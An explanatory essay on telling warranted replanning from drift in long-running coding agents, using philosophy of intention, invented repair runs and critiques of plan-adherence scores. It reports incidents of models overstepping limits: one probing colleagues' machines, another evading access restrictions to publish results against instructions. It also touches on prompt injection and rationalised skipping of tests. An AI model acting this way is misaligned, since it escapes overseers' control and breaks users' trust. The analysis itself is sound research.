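# Telling warranted replanning from unmotivated drift in long-horizon AI agents

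## Plans, goals and the ways an agent can leave a plan

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Developers now give agents jobs that can take hundreds of actions, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. An agent on such a job often has a plan, but it often departs from it. Sometimes the agent has learned something that makes the plan wrong and is right to change course, but it can also drift from the plan for no reason. In both cases its actions no longer match the plan, so researchers measuring an agent's reliability need a way to tell the two apart.

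### The agent loop and long tasks

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with workflows. In a workflow, prewritten code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points. In an agent, the model chooses each next action, which suits problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. The drawback is that an agent stays on its plan only if the model keeps choosing actions that fit it.

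*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model outputs a message to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The full record of the agent's actions and observations during a task is called its trajectory.

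Every result goes into the prompt, so a plan written at the start of the job makes up less and less of what the model reads. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it passes a set length. After that, the model sees only as much of the plan as the shorter version preserves. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 trajectories of programming agents in *From Plan to Action*, and suspect that a plan loses influence as error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate after it.

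*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment between start and completion. A long-horizon task needs many steps whatever the size of the model's context window, and an agent can complete one with a small window if its harness summarises earlier steps along the way. The "time horizon" common in reports on AI progress is instead the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an agent completes at a fixed rate of success. The survey's definition sets no minimum for a long horizon, but for the study of plans, a task is long enough once the agent can learn something partway through that it could not have known at the start.

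### Goals and plans

A goal is the outcome someone has asked the agent to bring about, and a plan is a stated sequence of steps that should lead to it. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes an agent whose goal is to feed a family of four for a weekend. Its plan is to buy the food, cook pasta for Saturday's lunch and make a salad for Sunday. If the shop has run out of pasta and the agent cooks rice instead, it has changed its plan but still has the same goal.

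Researchers also study a different failure, goal drift, in which an agent stops pursuing the outcome its user asked for. A test for goal drift would not detect an agent that leaves its plan for no reason while still working towards the right outcome.

Whether an agent has left its plan depends on how finely the plan divides the work. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) defines a plan as a sequence of individual tool calls. Liu and colleagues study plans made of broad phases such as "patch the code". An agent that opens a different file than it intended has left a plan of tool calls but may still be following a plan of phases.

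Most plans also leave some details open on purpose. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which presents an early design for a planning agent, calls such plans partial. For example, someone may decide to buy a book and settle the route to the shop and the means of payment later. Settling those details fills in the plan and doesn't depart from it. The paper also uses "plan" only for what an agent has adopted, not for recipes it merely knows. This distinction fits language models loosely, but it raises the possibility that a plan in an agent's prompt is a recipe the agent never adopted, in which case the agent had no commitment to lose.

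Agents also differ in how far ahead they plan. An agent that plans each step after seeing the result of the last has hardly any plan to leave. If it plans the whole job first, it has a full plan that it can leave, and it will see most of the evidence against that plan after writing it. On well-defined data tasks, *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* found that planning in full and replanning only when something goes wrong matched the accuracy of step-by-step planning with fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Chen and colleagues caution that such tasks favour this method. The less predictable the environment, the less likely it is that an early plan will still hold later in the job.

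### Where the plan comes from

Agents write some plans for themselves. Codex has a built-in tool, `update_plan`, which the model uses to record its plan and later replace it. In the tool definition that Bolin reproduces, each call must contain a plan, but an explanation is optional. An agent can therefore replace its plan without giving a reason in the call. Its active plan is the latest version it has stated. After a replacement, an evaluator has to decide whether to compare the agent's actions with the active plan or the original, and the two comparisons can give completely different results.

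Other plans come with the instructions. Several coding agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, have a repair procedure in the system prompt, the standing text that the developer puts before every task. Liu and colleagues call such a plan "advisory" because nothing enforces it. Actions that match the plan are also weak evidence that the agent is following it. When the researchers deleted the plan from SWE-agent's prompt, most runs with Devstral-small, one of the four models they tested, still went through the same phases in the same order, apparently because of habits learned in training.

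A standing rule, such as a project's policy on code style, applies throughout the work, but a step in a plan given in the instructions can become pointless before the agent reaches it. Developers keep standing rules in context files that the agent reads at the start. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 of these rules against agents' real contributions to public software projects and found mean compliance of 59.8%, with a sharp split between rules that agents always followed and rules that they never followed. Because plan steps can become pointless partway through the work, the figure is weak evidence of how agents treat plans.

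Some plans are approved by a user before the agent carries them out. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reads files and runs exploratory commands, then presents a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software blocks edits until the user approves, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can send the plan back with comments or edit its text directly. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar arrangement in another product. Reviewing a plan gives a team the chance to object early. Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* contrasts this with the older habit in which only one engineer knows the method until reviewers see the finished code.

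An agent needs a good reason to rewrite its own working notes, but it may also need permission to rewrite a plan that someone has approved, because that person is now relying on it. Whether such a change is warranted therefore depends partly on whether the agent had the authority to make it. Software offers limited help with this. A user who approves a plan in Claude Code can let the agent continue in automatic mode, where a second model screens its actions for danger and for going beyond the request, which is different from comparing each action with the approved steps.

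### Four outcomes

A departure is any mismatch between the plan and what the agent does, whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues found that agents skip steps, take them out of order and add steps that aren't in the plan. Some departures are revisions, in which the agent changes the plan. In others, the agent leaves the plan unchanged but fails to carry it out. To judge a departure, an evaluator needs to know whether the situation called for a revision and whether the agent changed course.

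| | The agent changed course | The agent kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **The situation called for a revision** | Warranted revision | Missed revision |
| **The situation did not call for one** | Drift | Correct persistence |

A warranted revision is based on reasons the agent had at the time and stays within the agent's authority. Drift is a departure from the plan without an adequate reason, even if the agent supplies one afterwards. A missed revision is keeping to a plan after the available information has shown that it will not work. Correct persistence is carrying out a plan that is still sound.

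The top left cell covers fewer cases than it appears to. Cariani separates the question of when an agent should reconsider its plan from how it should then revise it, and an agent can be right to reconsider but revise the plan wrongly. If it learns that step three is impossible and responds by dropping step four, that change is drift, because the situation called for a different revision.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "drift" in a related but different sense. It defines "state drift" as acting on an outdated fact even though the update is in the model's context. An agent that does this will tend to continue with a plan that the update has ruled out, which is listed in the table as a missed revision.

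Bratman and colleagues drew up a forerunner of this table in 1988. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and plans to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube. In the first version, she finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, so she reconsiders and turns it up instead of using a new tube. In the second, she finds that the old tube is repairable and deliberates at length before choosing repair. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but not by enough to justify the effort of deliberating. In the third, she notices a spare tube of another type but goes ahead with the one she had planned to use, without considering the spare. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much better the spare is and how much effort it would have taken to compare the two.

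Their taxonomy classifies cases by whether the agent reconsidered its plan, while the table above classifies them by whether it changed the plan. A Rosie who reconsiders and then keeps her plan therefore falls under correct persistence, however much effort the reconsidering took. That effort still matters, as they point out, so a slightly better alternative does not by itself call for a revision. They also argue that a designer cannot eliminate both pointless reconsideration and missed worthwhile changes. Making the agent less ready to reconsider reduces the first but increases the second, and making it readier does the opposite.

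A score that counts only departures rewards one side of that trade and ignores the other. It merges the rows of the table, so that warranted revisions and drift both lower the score while missed revisions and correct persistence both leave it intact. Let *p* be the share of tasks that call for a revision, *r* the rate at which the agent makes the right revision on those tasks, and *f* the rate at which it leaves its plan on the rest. If it makes no wrong revisions on the first group, its departure rate is

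*d* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A good agent has *r* near 1 and *f* near 0, but *d* alone determines neither. Suppose 20 of 100 hypothetical tasks call for a revision. An agent that revises on exactly those 20 departs from its plan 20 times and makes no mistakes. An agent that keeps to its plan on those 20 and drifts on 20 others also departs 20 times, but it gets 40 tasks wrong. If fewer departures meant a better score, the best score would go to an agent that never revises, which makes 20 mistakes. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator has to know which tasks called for a revision, which a count of departures doesn't show.

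### A running example: four runs of one repair

The following example is invented, though its plan closely follows the one in the system prompts that Liu and colleagues studied. A user asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a program. The plan has four steps:

1. Locate the fault.
2. Write a failing test, meaning a short piece of code that fails because of the fault and should pass once the fault is gone.
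3. Patch the code.
4. Validate the patch.

In run A, the agent locates the fault and finds that the repository, the project's store of code, already has a failing test for it. The agent reports this and uses that test instead of writing one. Then it patches the code and validates the patch with a new test. This is an announced and warranted revision, because step two was meant to provide a test that exposes the fault and the existing test does that.

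In run C, as in run A, the agent locates the fault, runs an existing test, patches the code and then validates with a new test. But the existing test is unrelated to the fault and the agent gives no reason for using it, so this is drift. To distinguish the two runs, someone has to check what the existing test covers, or look for a stated reason and find none.

Real agents make similar substitutions. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repair tasks, Liu and colleagues saw agents give up early on writing tests to reproduce the fault and instead validate their patches with the repository's existing tests. The order of the agents' actions does not show whether they had a reason like the one in run A or, as in run C, no reason.

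**Run B.** The agent goes through all four steps in order, but the test it writes in step two checks nothing. The step required a test that fails because of the fault, and this one cannot. A list of the agent's actions would suggest that it correctly persisted with the plan. Because it had no reason to write an empty test, this is drift within a step.

**Run D** is a missed revision. The agent learns that the fault lies in an outside library, code that the project uses but does not maintain. It still completes all four steps of the plan and patches code that was not at fault.

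## What makes a change of plan warranted

Run A of the repair example was a warranted revision because the existing test already exposed the fault. A first attempt to say what makes a change warranted in general could list five conditions:

1. The agent has a reason that it lacked when it planned.
2. The reason bears on something the plan depended on.
3. The change is no larger than the reason supports.
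4. The agent keeps its goal.
5. The agent is entitled to make the change.

Run A meets all five, but most of them, as worded, fail in harder cases. Any such list is also open to the objection that it presupposes an agent needs a reason to leave its plan.

### Why plans resist change

The philosopher Donald Davidson, quoted in Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), likens an intention about the future to an interim report. It gives one's judgement of what to do based on what one knows now. If he is right, a plan has no force beyond the reasons for it, so an agent whose beliefs change should ask what is best now and needs no separate justification for leaving the plan.

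Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) set out the main alternative, in which intentions are parts of larger, partial plans. People make such plans because deliberation takes time and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. In the 1992 paper, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, and other arrangements come to depend on that intention. He rules out the afternoon limousine to the airport because he is seeing a friend then, and his spouse makes plans to meet him. If he reconsidered the flight, he would have to reconsider these arrangements too.

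Reconsidering therefore has a downside, which Bratman weighs against its benefit. Let *G* be the gain from switching to the best alternative and *C* the downside of reconsidering, including the risk to other plans. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if *G* > *C*. When *G* is positive but smaller than *C*, as it was when Rosie deliberated over repairing the old tube, it is reasonable not to reconsider. Davidson's view amounts to setting *C* to zero.

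An agent can't measure *G* without doing the thinking it is trying to avoid. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits, which settle without deliberation whether they reconsider. Keeping a plan is rational when it results from a habit that serves the person well enough in the long run. Part of that benefit comes from other people, since it is worth going out of one's way to keep a lunch appointment with a friend who rarely reconsiders such appointments.

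The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that if someone follows a moral rule only because it does good overall, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would obviously do more good. Bratman accepts the same objection for plans. In his view, once it is obvious to the agent that the benefits of a change outweigh its drawbacks, the agent must reconsider, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement.

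Edward McClennen, another philosopher, thinks that a plan can bind even then. In his puzzle, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason to drink. McClennen argues that the rational person drinks anyway, because only people with a policy of sticking to such plans can form the intention and win the money. Bratman disagrees about people but conjectures that McClennen's approach may suit machines. A designer can build in whichever strategy works best in the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine follow an obviously inferior plan. A developer could therefore have good reason to forbid an agent from abandoning certain plans on its own judgement.

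Bratman also raised the bootstrapping problem, which is that if planning to do something gave people a reason to do it, they could create a reason to do anything just by planning it. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, replies by distinguishing reconsidering an intention from revising it. A firm intention gives a person a reason not to reopen the question of what to do. Once the question is open, the earlier decision is only one consideration among many and may well be outweighed.

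More recently, Bratman has argued that coherent plans are essential to governing oneself, not merely useful, as Stanford News reported in *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*. It is hard to say whether that applies to a language model. The arguments from limited resources and coordination carry over more easily, because reconsidering uses computation and space in the context window, and because users rely on plans. How much force these arguments give a plan varies a lot. Davidson is nearly right about private notes that an agent can easily redo and nobody else reads, but much further from right about a plan that a team has approved and begun to organize its work around.

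### Rethinking without new evidence

Bratman holds that someone with no new belief or desire should normally leave a plan alone. A new belief doesn't require new evidence, however, because an agent can find a flaw by checking its plan against material it has had from the start. Suppose the user's report in the repair example lists two symptoms, and the agent has planned a test that covers only one. Halfway through step two, it notices the omission and decides to write a second test. It has no new evidence, but it now believes that the planned test could pass while half the fault remained, so the revision is clearly warranted. The first condition should therefore require a reason that the agent had not considered when it planned, whether or not the evidence is new.

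That wording could be too broad. A language model that answers the same question twice can weigh the same considerations differently each time, and a change of opinion that arises this way is not a discovery. The omitted symptom is a discovery because anyone can check it against the user's report. An agent that finds a flaw by rethinking should be able to point to it in the material it already had. If it merely prefers another plan this time, it has no new reason to switch.

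Holton's work on weakness of will gives another reason to be cautious about fresh verdicts. He uses "resolution" to mean an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations they expect to have. He thinks weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of those inclinations, rather than action against one's own better judgement, as philosophers have traditionally thought. Suppose someone resolves in the morning to work all evening, knowing that other things will tempt them. By the evening they may sincerely believe that going out is better. In a later book that Liberman quotes in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Holton writes that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement" and not simply by overcoming it.

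To judge whether a change of plan is warranted, it is useful to ask whether the reason for it is one the plan was meant to withstand. An evaluator who asks only what someone judged best at the moment of breaking a resolution would find nothing wrong. Suppose an agent plans to write a test before patching a bug, partly so that it won't skip the test when hurried. The fact that testing slows the repair is no reason to drop the test, since the agent could have foreseen this when it planned. If each run takes three hours instead of a minute, however, the agent has learned something that could justify a change. Holton similarly allows that someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be stubborn to persist if the thirst proved far worse than expected.

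This argument applies to language models even if they have no desires, because a habit learned in training can also push an agent towards an action regardless of the evidence.

Critics have attacked the account in ways that matter less for evaluators than for people trying to keep resolutions. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) asks why a resolution should hold at the moment of temptation, when the reasons for giving in are so vivid. An evaluator who reads the trajectory afterwards does not face that temptation and can compare the agent's reason for changing plan with what the agent knew when it planned. *What in the world is weakness of will?* reports experiments on how people use the phrase and concludes that Holton's earlier account was not quite right, because the ordinary notion is a looser cluster of features. Evaluators can still distinguish a new reason from a foreseen pressure, even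 if "weakness of will" is the wrong name for ignoring that distinction.

### Reasons that bear on the plan

New information can also be irrelevant to whether a plan should change. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. If they came to believe that they couldn't get to the theatre, they would have to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend what they believe to be impossible. If they learned of another reason to see the play, they would have no cause to reconsider. Bratman thinks that discoveries that count against the plan without ruling it out, such as theatre tickets costing more than expected or a string quartet playing nearby, can prompt reconsideration but don't always call for it.

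The quartet exposes a problem with the second condition. If a plan depends only on what must be true for its steps to work, the quartet is irrelevant, and a far better alternative could never justify a revision. If the plan also depends on there being nothing better to do, any slightly more attractive option would count, and the agent could leave its plan at every turn. Comparing *G* with *C* avoids both results, because an alternative then matters when it is better by more than the effort of considering and adopting it. Suppose the repair agent expects to need 40 more actions under its current plan and finds a method that seems to need 30. If working out the new method would take 15 actions, the agent should keep its plan, because the method would save only 10. If carrying out the method took 10 actions instead of 30, it would save 30, and the agent should switch.

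The information also has to be credible. Suppose the agent reads a comment in the code which says that the faulty module is no longer in use, so that repairing it would be pointless. Before reading it, the agent would have put the chance of this at 5%. Suppose such comments appear in 80% of modules that really are out of use and, through error or neglect, in 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule the chance rises to

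(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

That is a good reason to check whether anything still uses the module, but not to abandon the repair. If whoever wrote the comment wanted to stop the repair and would have written it in either case, the comment is not evidence and the chance stays at 5%. An agent that can't tell who wrote the comment should put the chance somewhere in between, which makes checking even more valuable.

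A hostile source can also write instructions instead of claims. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will read and obey it. A sentence such as "skip validation and publish the patch" gives the agent no information about whether validation is needed. At most, it shows that someone wants the agent to skip validation, which matters only if that person has authority over the task.

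A change of plan can be warranted even when it relies on a credible source that turns out to be wrong. If the project's official documentation lists a function as removed, and the agent has no sign that the documentation is out of date, its revision is warranted even though the function still exists.

### The size of the change

Suppose the agent discovers while patching that a function it planned to call has been renamed, and responds by rewriting the entire module. The discovery is real and the plan did depend on the old name, but the discovery justifies changing only one line.

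The number of altered steps is a poor measure of whether a change is too large, because steps depend on one another. In run D, the test, the patch and the validation all rested on the belief that the fault was in the project's own code, so discovering that it wasn't would have justified changing all three. A step that didn't rest on that belief should stay as it was, unless changing it would be worthwhile in itself. The agent therefore has to compare *G* and *C* for each part of the change as well as for the new plan as a whole. Otherwise it can use one justified change to excuse others made at the same time. When an agent combines supported and unsupported changes, only the supported ones are warranted revisions, and the rest are drift.

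OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real incident in which a model's response went further than its trigger warranted. During tests of new safeguards, a model built for very long tasks found that a computing resource had disappeared. It then began exploring other machines assigned to the same user, and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI judged that it had no good reason to do so, though it rated the incident low in severity. A missing resource is a reason to look for a replacement or ask what happened, and neither requires access to a colleague's machine.

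### The goal and the purposes of the steps

The condition that an agent keep its goal is also hard to apply to run D. If the agent had stopped and reported that the fault lay outside the project, it would have given up the repair the user asked for, but stopping was probably the best thing it could do. Repairing some other fault instead would have been wrong. The condition should therefore let an agent stop when it can't reach the goal, but not replace the goal with another, because that decision belongs to the user.

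A plan also usually serves purposes that the stated goal leaves out. For example, the user may want a test for this fault to stay in the repository to catch the fault if it recurs. An agent that repairs the program without leaving a test reaches the goal but deprives the user of that protection, and it should weigh this loss before abandoning step two. Run A involved no such loss because the repository already held the test.

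How closely an agent needs to follow a plan's steps depends on what the plan is for. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a study of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, opens by contrasting two ways of navigating. A European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it, so when something unexpected happens, he first alters the plan and then responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only an objective. He steers by the wind, the waves and the stars, and can point to his objective at any moment but can't describe his course.

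Suchman argues that all human action, however carefully planned, is basically like the Trukese navigator's. Plans are necessarily vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances they will act in. People use plans as one resource among others when deciding what to do. In the 1987 book based on this study, she writes that it is as wrong to imagine that plans control actions as to imagine that a map controls a traveller's movements. *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (2023), a Norwegian teaching note on the book, uses this line as its epigraph.

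If Suchman is right, mismatches between plans and actions are normal and don't by themselves show that anything has gone wrong. An evaluator can still call a departure drift, because that is a judgment about whether the agent had an adequate reason for it, whereas Suchman's claim is about what produces an action. Even the Trukese navigator could drift in this sense, by turning away from his objective when nothing in the wind, waves or stars gave him reason to.

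In *Of maps and scripts*, Schmidt (1999) objects that some plans do work as scripts, especially when many people depend on one another. His example is Foss Electric, a Danish maker of instruments for testing milk. Its programmers had always worked alone or in pairs, but then eleven of them had to build one system, which grew to about 200,000 lines of code. Meetings and shared offices were not enough to keep track of the work, and the team nearly gave up its software goals. The programmers recovered by adopting a standard form for reporting faults, with set procedures for classifying and correcting them. If one programmer had improvised, even sensibly, some twenty testers and designers could no longer have trusted the record.

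Schmidt also warns observers against reading a procedure literally and treating every difference between the text and people's practice as a contradiction. The people who use a procedure may never have understood it that way. An evaluator of agents therefore needs to find out how the user understood the plan before counting departures from it. An agent can change the steps of a plan that serves as a map, as long as it respects their purposes, but it needs permission to change the steps of a script because other people rely on them.

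### Authority to make the change

Permission matters most when the agent has a good reason to change the plan. Suppose a user has approved a plan and the agent then learns something that makes another plan better, but nobody has asked the user about switching. The agent knows the technical case for the change, but it usually doesn't know what the user has done or decided because of the plan, such as promising something to a colleague or deciding to leave a file untouched until next week. Its estimate of *C* is therefore likely to be too low, and it can correct the estimate only by asking. A good reason entitles the agent to propose the revision, but it needs the user's agreement to carry it out.

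An agent can make some changes without asking the user. It can decide details that the approved plan doesn't specify, such as variable names or the order in which it reads files. It can also adapt the plan if the user's approval included permission to do so. If waiting for an answer would cause harm, the agent can take the smallest reversible step that prevents the harm, such as pausing a job that is overwriting data, and then ask.

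OpenAI reports that a model went beyond its authorised scope during an internal evaluation. The task was a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way around technical restrictions on its outside access, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI later paused internal use of the model because of this and similar incidents.

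OpenAI mentions an instruction rather than an approved plan, but an instruction to post "only" in one place leaves less room for interpretation than most plans do. The model had some reason to post publicly, since entrants submit their work that way. But the benchmark's instructions had no authority over where OpenAI published its results, and OpenAI had already decided that. If the model found the two sets of instructions hard to reconcile, it could have asked. The block on outside access was further evidence that the model lacked permission, but the model treated the block as an obstacle.

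### Judging by what the agent knew

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The method's usefulness does not make the departure warranted, because it did not give the model permission to publish.

Results are just as misleading about the quality of an agent's reasons. Suppose that, on the evidence so far, an agent's current plan has a 30% chance of success and a revised plan has an 80% chance without using more resources. If the agent switches, it will still fail in one case out of five, but its decision is equally good in all five. An evaluator who judged by results would mark a fifth of these sound revisions as mistakes and credit an agent that drifted from its plan and found a fix by luck. Two agents that make the same choice for the same reason on the same information should get the same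 verdict, even if only one succeeds.

The history relevant to a change of plan includes how the agent formed the original plan. Livingston (1993) explains in *Le dilemme de Bratman* that Bratman's theory covers both whether an agent was rational when it formed its intention and what reasons it had when it decided to act. If an agent carelessly overlooked half of the user's report when it planned, the fault lies in the original plan, and a later revision that corrects it is still warranted.

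An agent also should not benefit from avoiding information. In run C, the agent could have opened the test in a single action and seen that it had nothing to do with the fault, so not knowing this does not excuse its decision. It is fair to judge an agent by what it knew and what it would have learned from any check that was clearly worth making.

Results do matter when taken over many revisions. If revisions made for a certain kind of reason fail much more often than agents expected, that kind of reason is weaker than it looked, and developers should train agents to give it less weight. Bratman similarly judges a habit of reconsideration by its expected long-run effects, and a single decision by whether it came from a reasonable habit.

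### What counts as drift

The hard cases change the list considerably. A revision is warranted if it meets the following conditions, judged by what the agent knew or should have checked when it made the change:

1. The agent acts on a credible reason that it had not taken into account when it planned, and the reason is not a pressure that the plan was there to withstand.
2. The reason shows that a step won't work, that the steps won't lead to the goal, or that an alternative is better by more than the cost of switching.
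3. Every part of the change rests on that reason or repays its own cost.
4. The agent doesn't put another goal in place of the one it was given.
5. The agent has the authority to make the change or gets permission from someone who does.

**Drift is a departure from something the active plan had settled, made without a reason that meets the first three conditions.** If the agent has an adequate reason but lacks the authority, or replaces the user's goal, the result is an unauthorised revision. That is also unwarranted, but the remedy is different, because the agent needs to learn to ask. Training it to stick more closely to its plans would instead cause more missed revisions.

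One kind of drift is a lapse, in which the plan stops influencing what the agent does. The agent skips steps without deciding to. The plan's text may be gone from the context window, or it may still be there but have no effect. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

Sometimes the plan still has some influence but a learned routine is stronger. Holton points out that the behaviour people resolve to give up, such as lighting a cigarette, is often automatic, so they have to keep monitoring themselves to stop. Liu and colleagues' experiment deleting SWE-agent's plan suggests that agents have strong routines too. The routine there matched the plan, so it caused no departure. If a plan put the phases in an unusual order, the same routine could cause drift even though the agent could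 still read the instructions.

In a rationalised departure, the agent offers a reason, but the reason comes from whatever is pulling it away from the plan. Suppose that in step two the agent tries several times to write a test that fails and can't, then declares the fault too simple to need a test and moves on to the patch. Nothing it has found supports this, and it showed no sign of thinking so until the test became difficult. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) examines how moral resolutions overcome rationalisations of this kind, which temptation readily produces.

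Holton separates rationalisation from honest error. A person is not weak-willed for dropping a resolution if they have become convinced, even unreasonably, that it rested on a false premise, unless that conviction is a rationalisation triggered by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. An agent's sincere but badly reasoned departure from its plan still counts as drift, because the reason was inadequate. But the fault is in the agent's reasoning, so reminding it of the plan would not help.

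All of these can produce the same sequence of actions. The agent in run C may have lost track of step two or fallen back on a routine of running whatever tests exist. If the agent had claimed, without opening the test, that the test covered the fault, the departure could have been a rationalisation or an honest error, and an evaluator would need evidence beyond the claim to tell which.

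## What plain adherence scores measure and what they misclassify

The simplest adherence scores take a plan and a list of the agent's actions and measure how well the two match. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the plainest one. If the plan has *m* steps and the agent takes *t* actions, the scorer compares the first action with the first step, the second action with the second step, and so on until the shorter list runs out:

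adherence = (number of positions where action and step match) / min(*m*, *t*)

A score that compares the plan and the actions position by position, over the length of the shorter list, can easily be misleading. An agent that reads one extra file and then carries out a four-step plan in order scores 0, because every step is one place late. If it carries out the first step and then gives up, it scores 1, because the shorter list has only one entry and that entry matches.

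*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, repeats the formula but describes plan adherence as the probability that a sequence of actions will complete the task, which is a different quantity. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. When agents could revise the rest of their plan after each step, they completed every step they had planned, for an adherence of 1.00, but succeeded on only 55% to 66% of the tasks.

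### From actions to phases

Liu and colleagues avoid the alignment problem by comparing phases instead of single actions. Their standard plan for program repair has the same four steps as the running example: navigation (N), reproduction (R), patching (P) and validation (V). Software labels each action with a phase, which turns a trajectory into a string of letters. Actions outside the four phases, such as running the repository's existing tests, get their own letters. In one successful run, labeled N R R P V V V P V, the agent found the faulty file, wrote and ran a test, edited the code, validated the edit, then edited again to handle some unusual inputs and validated once more.

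The scorer computes three fractions from the string. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases in it, and *L* the set of phases that occur in the string. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once:

coverage = |Φ ∩ *L*| / |Φ|

For order, the scorer goes through the planned phases in sequence and notes the position *i* at which each one first occurs. It then finds the longest selection of those positions that rises from left to right, known as the longest increasing subsequence (LIS):

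order = LIS(*i*₁, …, *i*ₘ) / *m*

In one failed run, the agent wrote tests before exploring the code, so N, R, P and V first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence of these has three steps (for example, 1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4.

Fidelity goes down when phases from outside the plan appear:

fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *L*|

The compliance score is the geometric mean of the three, which a single low fraction pulls down further than it would an ordinary average:

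compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

A skipped phase lowers order as well as coverage, because a phase that never occurs has no first position. An agent that skips one of four phases and does nothing else wrong scores 0.83, while one that carries out all four with one out of place scores 0.91.

Scoring phases by their first occurrence matters more in long tasks. In the successful run above, all four phases had occurred by the fifth action. The agent could then have patched the code fifty more times without validating anything, and its score would still have been 1.00. Fidelity has a similar limitation. It depends on how many kinds of unplanned phase appear, not on how long the agent spends in them, so running one existing test lowers fidelity as much as running existing tests for the rest of the run.

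### The four repair runs, scored

In runs A and C, the agent used an existing test (E) instead of writing the new one in the plan. Both runs therefore omit the planned reproduction phase and add an unplanned phase, so each scores (3/4 × 3/4 × 4/5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.77.

| Run | Phases | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N E P V | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.77 | Warranted revision |
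| C | N E P V | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.77 | Drift |
| B | N R P V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Drift within a step |
| D | N R P V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Missed revision |

Run A is the only one in which the agent did nothing wrong, yet it ties for the lowest score. Run B gets full marks even though it complied only in form, since its test checked nothing. Liu and colleagues define reproduction as writing tests that fail on the faulty code, so a labeller could catch run B by running every new test, but not by going only by the type of action. In run D the agent carried out all four phases, so no improvement in the labelling would lower its score.

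Changing the formula's weights or fitting it to thousands of labelled runs would not fix this. If σ(*T*) is the string of phases in trajectory *T*, any score that depends only on the string and the plan is a function *f*(σ(*T*), plan). Runs A and C have the same string and the same plan, so every such *f* gives them the same score. Whether a departure is warranted depends on what the existing test covered, what the agent had read by then and who had approved the plan, and the string records none of those.

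Finer labels would separate run A from run C only if they recorded what an action established, such as "ran an existing test that fails because of the reported fault" instead of just "ran an existing test". But to apply the more specific label, someone has to read the test and compare it with the user's report, which is most of the work of judging the revision.

The errors don't cancel out over many tasks either. In the earlier example, two agents each left their plan on 20 of 100 tasks. If every departure looks like run A or run C, both agents average 0.95, although one made no mistakes and the other made 40. An agent that never revises its plan averages 1.00.

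### Compliance and success in 21,120 trajectories

A score that can't identify drift might still be useful if it predicted failure. Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Each model attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real bug reports on GitHub, under eight versions of the plan. These runs make up 16,000 of the study's 21,120 trajectories. They also repeated the standard setting three times and ran every setting on tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

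| Plan in the prompt | Tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for all four models, with the largest losses for the DeepSeek models |
| Without reproduction | Fewer for all four |
| Without validation | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
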